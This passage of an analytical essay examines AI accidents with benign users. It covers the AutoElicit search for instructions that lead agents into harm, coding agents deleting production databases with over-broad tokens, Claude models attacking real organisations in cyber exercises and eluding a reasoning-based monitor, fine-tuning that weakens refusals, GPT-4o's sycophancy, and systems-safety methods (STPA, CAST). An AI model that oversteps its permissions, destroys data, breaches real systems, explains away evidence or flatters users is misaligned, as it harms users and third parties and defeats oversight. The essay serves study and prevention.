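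That is a reasonable way to focus research, but it leaves out some of the harm to benign users, who lose the file either way. The two are also hard to tell apart in practice. The researchers look for harmful plans in the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, but they acknowledge that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They had to judge one agent, OpenAI's Operator, by its actions because it doesn't show its reasoning.

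AutoElicit starts with tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer jobs for testing agents. For each task, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and rewrites the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Three other models score each rewrite, checking, for example, that it sounds like something a user would type, has a safe interpretation, and doesn't ask for the harm. This cost a few hundred dollars and turned 66 tasks into 361 starting instructions, which the researchers call seed perturbations.

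An agent then carries out each instruction on a real desktop system. Another model summarises the agent's actions, and an evaluator decides whether they caused harm. If they didn't, AutoElicit uses the evaluation to revise the wording and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Every revision has to pass the checks for realism and harmlessness before the agent receives it.

The table shows how often the search succeeded when GPT-5 revised the instructions.

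| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the agents, because each agent received a different selection of instructions. The evaluator rated about a tenth of the Haiku runs as causing high or critical harm.

These rates measure how often a deliberate search found failures, and everyday users would encounter such failures much less often. Every starting instruction was already paired with a plausible harm, and most of the successes came only after AutoElicit revised the wording. Allowing up to ten tries also raises the rates, just as repeated attempts help an attacker.

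The results also don't show that the original tasks were safe. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers ran each unmodified task five times and kept only those that caused no harm, so the baseline of zero results from this selection. Five runs are too few to reveal an occasional failure.

The evaluator made mistakes as well. Three researchers checked a sample of its reported successes and confirmed 79.5 per cent. They agreed with it in 98 per cent of the cases where it found no harm.

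Jones and colleagues also gave 117 human-verified instructions, unchanged, to seven other agents. Each agent tried each instruction three times. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 per cent of the instructions caused harm at least once, so the failures were not limited to the models on which AutoElicit had found them. A small test of Claude 4.6 Opus, using starting instructions that had led to severe harm with Haiku, also produced high rates of harm, but Anthropic has since released several newer models.

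AutoElicit's search uses a technique from security research, where automated jailbreaks also revise a prompt repeatedly until a model complies. Because benign users have no harmful goal to start from, AutoElicit has a model choose a harm first and then work backwards to an innocent request that might cause it. Engineers can use the results to find and fix weak points, but they would need records of ordinary use to learn how often people encounter them.

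In one recurring pattern, agents deleted too much after vague requests to clean something up. Jones and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reliably preserve data, limit the scope of their changes or use the fewest permissions necessary unless someone tells them to.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

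The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it found some login credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, to do this, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete production data.

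Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too. The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies couldn't see the bookings of arriving customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and it recovered all of the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane wrote before the recovery, and the loss of three months of bookings turned out to be temporary.

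Crane complained that Railway gave every token full permissions, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, the token in this case could do far more than its purpose required.

The agent had safety rules, so an unstated constraint doesn't fully explain the deletion. One rule prohibited destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane regards the deletion as a violation of this rule. The rule's wording doesn't cover databases, but an engineer would see that its purpose does. Writing more rules helps only if the agent applies them sensibly to cases their writers didn't foresee.

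When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation may be accurate, but a language model can write a convincing account of an earlier action without reliable information about what caused it, so the command, the token and the missing delay are better evidence of why the deletion happened.

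Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now also covers those sent by programs. The delay protects customers equally from careless employees, confused agents and thieves. Limiting what a token can do is a standard security measure against thieves, and it would also have stopped this agent.

Human approval can be less effective than it sounds. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on alexeyondata. He was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud services according to a file recording what exists. The file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates of everything.

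Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of services. The agent replaced the new file with the old one, which listed the real platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. It then proposed using Terraform to remove everything on the list, saying this would be cleaner and simpler.

The explanation sounded sensible, so Grigorev let it continue. The command destroyed the platform and its automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the database about 24 hours later.

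Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He had also overruled its advice to keep two projects separate. Separating them would have cost perhaps $5 to $10 more a month. He could have stopped the final command, but he couldn't judge it properly because he didn't know which file the agent was using. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

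There have been similar cases before and since. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. In September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes that loss to junctions, which are folders that lead to another location on the disk. If the agent understood which files the user wanted to keep but mishandled the junctions, AutoElicit's definition would exclude the case as a plain mistake.

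### When the testers made the mistake

Crane and Grigorev wanted routine maintenance, but some people with no hostile aim ask a model to carry out a cyberattack, because developers need to know how dangerous a new model could be. They usually give it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also placed no limits on where the model could look.

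In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The models behaved differently in each:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.
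- An internal research model entered a company's systems, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could no longer reach its target. It had tried several times to abandon the task.

In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had, "arguably reasonably", taken what they found to be a simulation. By its September report, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It called their reasoning biased because they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and their behaviour reckless because they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

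The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so during the task.

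Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. The model abandoned its original route in every replay only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of those replays.

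In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt explaining which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. The later experiments give less reason for confidence in such instructions. A reminder of the limits given immediately before the next action stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90 per cent of replays, but a reminder given three turns earlier did so in only 40 per cent. A warning at the start of a task lasting many hours might have had little effect by the end, although Anthropic didn't test that directly.

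These were accidents involving benign users if "benign" describes a user's intent rather than the request. The testers had asked for an attack, but they intended no harm to any real organisation and weren't trying to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic had deliberately left out the usual safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. A filter based only on the wording of the request would have classed the testers as adversaries.

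The organisations whose systems the models entered without authorisation needed the same defences as they would against a criminal, even though the testers had good intentions. The incidents were therefore safety failures for Anthropic and security breaches for those organisations.

The testers' mistake also doesn't determine what the models should have done. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the research model had the same kind of misleading prompt and eventually stopped, though it carried on in most replays from that point. If Anthropic had treated the incidents purely as a configuration error, it would have repaired the network and left the models' behaviour unchanged. Blaming only the models would have left the same configuration error possible in the next exercise.

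A model's mistaken belief can also mislead the systems that supervise it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. AutoElicit has the same difficulty, since it uses written reasoning to distinguish harmful plans from mistakes.

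Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. In simulated programming jobs that could be finished only by breaching the limits of the environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 tried in 15 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. As with AutoElicit, the researchers designed the tasks to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it happens to customers. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents.

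### Developers who weaken their own safeguards

Many companies adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good replies to customers. A developer who does this is also a benign user of the model and the training tools. The developer may test whether the new version answers customers well but never check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

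Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can make it less safe, even when the developer intends no harm. In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and others trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2, both now obsolete, on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model a set of harmful requests before and after the training. The share of answers that received the worst rating for harmfulness rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2.

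Qi and others later offered an explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Once a model has begun with "I can't help", a refusal usually follows. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes the model less likely to begin this way, even if none of the examples is harmful, and it has little other protection once it has begun to comply.

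Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safeguards more than others. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), Zihan Guan and others picked out 100 unusual examples from ordinary datasets and found that training on these alone severely weakened models' safeguards. An attacker could use such a set to get past a filter that checks training data for harmful content. A developer might include the same examples by chance, and a company that offers fine-tuning couldn't tell the attacker from the developer by reading the data. It would have to test the fine-tuned model for weakened safeguards.

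*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), by Minseon Kim and others, attributes much of the damage to poor training settings, such as how far each batch of examples changes the model. Better settings cut the share of unsafe replies from 16 to about 5 per cent without making the model less useful. That is encouraging for careful developers, but someone who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to look for those settings.

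Developers can also find it difficult to tell whether data is harmless. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing replies to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as teaching. A developer who collected code without checking it could end up with similar examples, although they were not benign in the way that Alpaca is.

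Large developers face a related problem when they first train a model. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one with a few exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. It left these exercises out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. Its scores on safety tests were slightly worse, but within the range Anthropic had seen before, so the company released it.

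Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness. In a later experiment, it trained a version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of exercises and scored the bias in its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic doesn't blame the practice of penalizing clarifying questions, but a developer can easily misjudge which questions are unnecessary. Employees notice every interruption, and a question that prevents an accident looks much like one that wastes their time.

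## How STAMP and STPA analyse an accident without an attacker

PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had guessed correctly, the token had carried fewer permissions, or deletions had been delayed, so calling any one of these failures "the cause" is fairly arbitrary. Investigators of plane crashes and chemical leaks often find such combinations. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a way to explain them.

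Under her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate control of behaviour that can lead to harm. Engineers apply the model with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for possible accidents while designing a system, and with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to analyse accidents that have already happened.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

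A car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Drivers reach the many islands off the state's coast by car ferry, with their engines off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars, and nobody could drive them off at the other end. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

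Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell this story in the *STPA Handbook* and ask which component of the car failed. No component failed. The device worked as its makers intended, and the drivers did nothing unusual. The makers had planned for a thief but overlooked something ordinary customers do with a car.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that engineers misunderstand such accidents because they confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product every day while leaking poison. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident that the procedure would have caused.

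The landing legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander gave off brief false signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software was written to treat such a signal as touchdown, so it shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers hadn't considered how the two would interact.

People can produce the same kind of accident. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. As was common practice, the first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them. The crew had also filled tanks at the front of the ship to lower its bow, because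 the port's loading ramp didn't suit this type of ferry. The car deck had no dividers to contain the water once it came in.

A sister ship had once made the crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. According to Leveson, the people who designed the ship, built the harbour and set the timetable each made reasonable decisions with the information they had, but none of them could see how those decisions would combine. She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers can't establish it by checking the parts one at a time.

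In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI. A model's benchmark scores, including those for fairness or safety, describe one component. They argue that good scores are necessary but don't show that a product is safe when people use it. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues supports them, since the models did far better alone than when members of the public used them. Kroll and colleagues add that a large language model looks like a single component but combines a vast number of inputs and human decisions.

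### What a chain of failures leaves out

Older methods of safety analysis focus on component failures. Engineers have used one of them, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), since the 1940s (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*). In FMEA, analysts list the components, the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident, such as a burst tank, and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, moisture could corrode the metal until it gives way under pressure. Engineers can prevent this with a thicker wall, a protective coating or a relief valve.

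Analysts can also assign probabilities to the failures. If an accident requires both failure A and failure B, and the two are independent, its probability is P(A) × P(B). Suppose an aircraft battery gives off smoke on one flight in 1,000, and the ventilation that should remove it fails on one flight in 1,000. If these failures are independent, smoke would reach the cabin on one flight in a million.

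Those figures are invented, but Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from 2013 in which the two failures were not independent. The battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation, so smoke couldn't escape. The correct formula is P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability that the ventilation fails once the battery has failed. If that probability is close to 1, smoke reaches the cabin about once in 1,000 flights, a thousand times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

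A careful analyst could have put the shared power supply into a fault tree, so this case doesn't discredit the method. The rental cars are a harder problem for it because every component worked, so an analyst who looked only for failures would have had nothing to put in the tree.

The assumption that analysts can examine parts separately also fails for conversations with a chatbot. When a user becomes dependent on the chatbot, each reply affects what the user writes next, so analysts can't calculate the risk over a hundred evenings of conversation by multiplying the failure rate for single messages.

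Leveson's model includes component failures but starts from constraints, which are conditions that must hold for the system to stay safe. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or software, enforces the constraint through control actions. It receives feedback on the results and chooses its next action using a process model, its representation of what it controls. An air traffic controller who wrongly believes a runway is empty has a flawed process model.

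Controllers form a hierarchy called the control structure. Pilots control an aircraft, air traffic controllers instruct pilots, and regulators set rules for both. Control here can be as loose as an insurance premium or a company's safety policy, and it doesn't imply that anyone obeys. An accident can happen because nobody was responsible for enforcing a constraint, because a controller took an unsafe action, or because a safe action had no effect. It can also happen because feedback was missing, late or misunderstood. The captain at Zeebrugge assumed that the ship's doors were shut, and he received no feedback showing that they were open.

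### STPA step by step on a chatbot

This section returns to the woman who quarrelled with her sister and came to confide only in a chatbot. Suppose that over the following month she sleeps less and less, and begins to suspect that her whole family is working against her. The analysis below is invented and doesn't describe any real company's product.

**Losses and hazards.** In the first step, analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, and then on the hazards that could lead to them. Here there are three losses:

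- L-1: a user dies, suffers an injury or becomes seriously ill.
- L-2: a user loses a relationship, a job or savings through a decision made in distress.
- L-3: other people learn what a user said in private.

Leveson and Thomas count a state as a hazard only if the designers have some control over it, so "the user is lonely" doesn't qualify. Nor does "the model is sycophantic", which describes one component and is a possible cause of a hazard. Three suitable hazards are:

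- H-1: the service strengthens a distressed user's false or hopeless beliefs (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: the service displaces sleep, treatment or human contact that a distressed user needs (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: the service reveals a private conversation without the user's consent (L-3).

Analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the service must not strengthen such beliefs. They can add a second constraint for when the first is violated, such as requiring the company to detect the problem and limit the damage.

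In the second step of STPA, analysts draw the control structure. They place the controllers with the most authority at the top and record what each controller can do and what information it receives.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets rules for the company, demands reports, imposes penalties | Incident reports, complaints, news stories |
| Company's managers | Set goals, pay for tests, approve or block a new version | Test results, usage figures, users' ratings |
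| Training and release process | Rewards some replies over others, replaces or withdraws a version | Scores on test conversations, ratings of single replies |
| Model | Asks questions, agrees, disagrees, suggests other help | The user's messages and any stored notes about her |
| User | Instructs the model, decides whom to see and when to sleep | The model's replies, her own feelings, other people's reactions |
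| Friends and family | Call, visit, disagree, fetch a doctor | What she tells them and what they notice |

Drawing the structure already shows a gap in the feedback. Her sister would probably be the first to notice that something was wrong, but she has no way to tell the model or the company. The managers see usage rise, which looks like success.

Placing the model above the user in the control structure is debatable, since she gives the instructions and can ignore the replies. Leveson and Thomas say that putting something at the wrong level usually has little effect on the results, because analysts examine both actions and feedback. Analysts will therefore find a bad reply whether they class it as an action or as feedback.

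**Unsafe control actions.** In the third step, analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model doesn't suggest talking to anyone else when the user has mentioned on several nights that she no longer calls her friends | H-2 |
| Given | The model agrees that her family is working against her when it has only her account of events | H-1 |
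| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The managers approve a new version before anyone has tested it in long conversations with distressed users | H-1, H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The model keeps up a comforting conversation until five in the morning when she has said that she hasn't slept for two nights | H-2 |

Every entry has to include the context that makes the action unsafe. Agreeing with someone about her family is usually harmless, and so is a long chat. This requirement suits harm that builds up slowly, because analysts can write the history ("on several nights") into the context.

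Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, which is plausible because a controller either acts or doesn't, and if it acts, the action itself, its timing or its duration may be wrong. But completeness applies only to the types, so analysts who never imagine a user staying up all night won't write the last entry.

In the final step, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could happen. They look for reasons a controller might take an unsafe action and reasons a safe action might not work.

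In the first, the woman starts a new conversation every night. The chatbot's memory feature has stored a note, based on her own messages, that her family excludes her, so the model receives her suspicion as an established fact. It doesn't receive the time of night or any sign that she has been writing for longer each week. Its process model is of a sensible person with a hostile family, so it agrees with her. The memory feature has worked as designed. Two constraints follow. Stored notes must distinguish a user's claims about other people from known facts, and signs that a user is deteriorating must carry over between conversations.

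In the second scenario, the model rightly suggests that she ring an old friend. She says she will, but is too ashamed after months of silence. The next night the model behaves as though she had made the call and doesn't raise it again. Leveson and Thomas list a common flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier actions succeeded, as the model does here. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which an indicator showed that a valve had power and operators took this to mean that it had moved. The constraint is that after suggesting other help, the service must find out whether the user got it and offer another route if she didn't.

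These constraints can conflict. To track signs of distress from one night to the next, the company has to keep a record of the user's mental state, which makes H-3 worse. The model should not keep an exhausted person talking until morning, but ending the conversation abruptly might hurt someone in crisis. Leveson gives the example of train doors, which must stay shut between stations but must open anywhere in an emergency. STPA reveals such conflicts early, but the designers still have to decide how to resolve them.

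None of the four steps required analysts to state what the woman was trying to achieve. Analysts using STPA work backwards from a loss instead of an attacker's goal, and use the list of controllers and their actions to narrow the search. They also include harm that occurs away from the screen, in her bedroom and her friendships. To add an adversary, they can ask in the final step who might tamper with an action or with feedback. For example, a former partner who knows her password might edit the stored notes.

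Unlike much safety work, STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to leave out an unsafe action because it seems unlikely or because a safeguard already exists. The results therefore include no probabilities, so a company that can fix only one of the two scenarios would need evidence from real conversations to choose between them.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found and many others, often involving software. Kim's *STPA to Subsea* cites one such trial, in which Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything its fault tree analysis had found, along with further design flaws and software errors. Finding more scenarios is an advantage only if some of them matter, and it doesn't by itself show that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

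### From forecasting to investigation

In CAST, analysts use the same kind of control structure to investigate a loss. They set out the events, examine the physical process, and move up the hierarchy, asking at each level why the controllers didn't prevent what happened below. For each controller, they record its responsibilities, unsafe actions, the circumstances in which it acted, and the flaws in its process model.

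MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* includes airline pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of a 2006 crash at Lexington, Kentucky. Comair flight 5191 took off from runway 26, which was too short for it, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew had broken the rules by talking for 40 seconds about things other than the flight, so an investigator could easily have stopped at pilot error.

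Nelson found that the crew believed they were on runway 22. Construction had changed the route to that runway, and their chart was out of date. The airport had faxed the airline a notice of the changes, but it wasn't in the crew's papers. The only air traffic controller on duty was short of sleep and cleared the flight for take-off without checking where it was. The airport authority believed that confused pilots would report any problem, but had set up no channel for them to do so. These problems would have remained even if the pilots had been replaced.

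### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account that OpenAI published on 29 April. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. OpenAI didn't use CAST, but the two accounts contain much of what a CAST analysis needs.

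OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory. Each had looked beneficial by itself. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

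Changing the weights on reward signals can make training favour flattery, even if each signal still measures what it did before. Suppose the total reward is w·A + (1−w)·B, where A is the score from the main signal, B is the score from users' ratings, and w is the weight on the main signal. A frank reply scores A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, and a flattering one scores A = 0.6 and B = 0.9. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights. If w is 0.9, the frank reply earns 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63, so training favours frankness. If w falls to 0.5, the frank reply earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. The change happens when w drops below two-thirds.

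OpenAI then tested the new version. It generally scored well on standard test sets. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide or health, but it used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

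No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't yet become part of the process. Expert staff who tried the model by hand didn't report sycophancy as such. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

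The company chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The table sets out what CAST would look for at each level. The entries are inferences from OpenAI's two accounts.

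| Level | Flawed process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A thumbs-up counted as a sign that the reply had been good for the user | How the user was doing days or weeks later |
| Testing | Good results on the existing tests counted as good behaviour in general | Any test of sycophancy |
| Decision to release | Managers took users' approval as better evidence than the experts' unease | A measurement that could confirm or dismiss what the experts had noticed |
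| Users | People assumed that ChatGPT's praise meant as much as it had the week before | An announcement that its behaviour had changed |

Kroll and colleagues describe a similar flaw in an American system for allocating health care. Its developers used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. In both cases, the developers used a convenient number as a proxy for what they cared about and had no feedback showing when the two differed.

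OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, so users had no reason to trust ChatGPT's praise less than before (last row of the table).

Removing the new reward signal, which an engineer would probably identify as the faulty component, might have fixed this update. But the signal alone does not explain why changes that looked good separately did harm together, or why every check let the result through, and the next harmful combination might not involve users' ratings. If an investigator blamed whoever approved the release, a successor with the same evidence might well make the same choice, because every formal test gave favourable results and the process gave the experts' doubts no formal weight.

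CAST also explains why a safety process could pass a model that was bad for its users. The tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with people who might use ChatGPT to hurt others. They did not cover a user asking whether to quit her job, or the harm of telling her she was right. OpenAI's understanding of how people used ChatGPT was out of date. The company says that advice on deeply personal matters hadn't been a primary focus because people had used ChatGPT much less in this way even a year earlier.

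The fixes OpenAI announced fit this diagnosis. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a better measure than a rating given seconds after a reply, but it may not reveal dependence, because a user who depends on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

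The analysis has the least evidence about senior management and regulators. CAST requires investigators to find out what pressures people were under, and Kroll and colleagues stress incentives such as the commercial pressure on Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. In its accounts, OpenAI mentions no deadline, rival product or budget, and no regulator or other outside body that could have delayed the release. OpenAI published both accounts within days and called its explanation of the training an early assessment. An outside investigator with access to staff and records might find different reasons for the decision.

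### Would any control structure look deficient afterwards?

A critic could say that investigators using CAST will always find a deficiency in the control structure, because no company can build every possible feedback channel. Once they know how an accident happened, they can draw in a channel that would have prevented it and label it "missing feedback".

The psychology behind this objection is well established. Dekker observes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people caught up in it did. Leveson wants CAST to minimise hindsight bias, and the MIT notes tell analysts to assume that people were doing reasonable things and to ask why their actions made sense to them. Richard Booth, a professor who discussed the inquiry into the Buncefield fuel depot explosion in England, considers complete objectivity impossible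 and argues that people who sincerely believe they have removed the bias are mistaken.

Booth is probably right that good intentions aren't enough, but investigators can check what was known at the time. OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, and the experts had voiced their unease before the release. Someone could therefore have pointed out in advance that a test for sycophancy was missing. By contrast, nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone suspected beforehand that ChatGPT's memory could make sycophancy worse. OpenAI found that it did in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

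Hindsight may still make the experts' warning seem clearer than it was. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and experts feel uneasy about 80 per cent of harmful updates and 30 per cent of harmless ones. They would then be uneasy about 35 per cent of all updates (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3), and only 23 per cent of those (0.08 ÷ 0.35) would be harmful. On these invented figures, a manager who released an update despite the experts' unease would usually be right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, but it doesn't state in its accounts how often the experts had worried about an update that turned out well, so nobody can judge how unreasonable the decision was.

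But the same figures are also a reason to act on the warning, because a 23 per cent chance of harming some of 500 million people would justify a short delay to investigate. The managers had no easy way to measure what was only a vague impression, and a test for sycophancy would have given them one. The lack of such a test was a flaw in the process even if the decision was defensible on the evidence they had.

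Predictions made in advance would be the best answer to the critic. Leveson and Thomas say that in some comparisons the analysts didn't know that the system they were studying had had an accident, and that only those using STPA found its cause. That is encouraging, but they don't say in the handbook how many other scenarios the analysts listed, and a long enough list will include most accidents. For a chatbot, analysts could list and rank the likely failures of control before a release, then compare the top of the list with what users report in the following weeks.

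## What systems-safety analysis finds in AI systems, and where it struggles

Researchers have tried STPA on several AI systems, including a hospital alarm, an insulin pump and an assistant that manages a calendar. They found hazards that testing the model alone would miss, such as a doctor who misunderstands an alarm or an engineering team that receives its safety requirements too late. Most of these studies are small, and none measured whether the analysis prevented any harm.

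### Three AI systems and nine control diagrams

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues examined whether analysts could use STPA on machine learning without changing the method. They chose three systems that differ in model type and in how much a person decides.

| System | Type of model | Role of the person | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements | A doctor decides what to do about each alarm | Conversations with the developers and a published paper |
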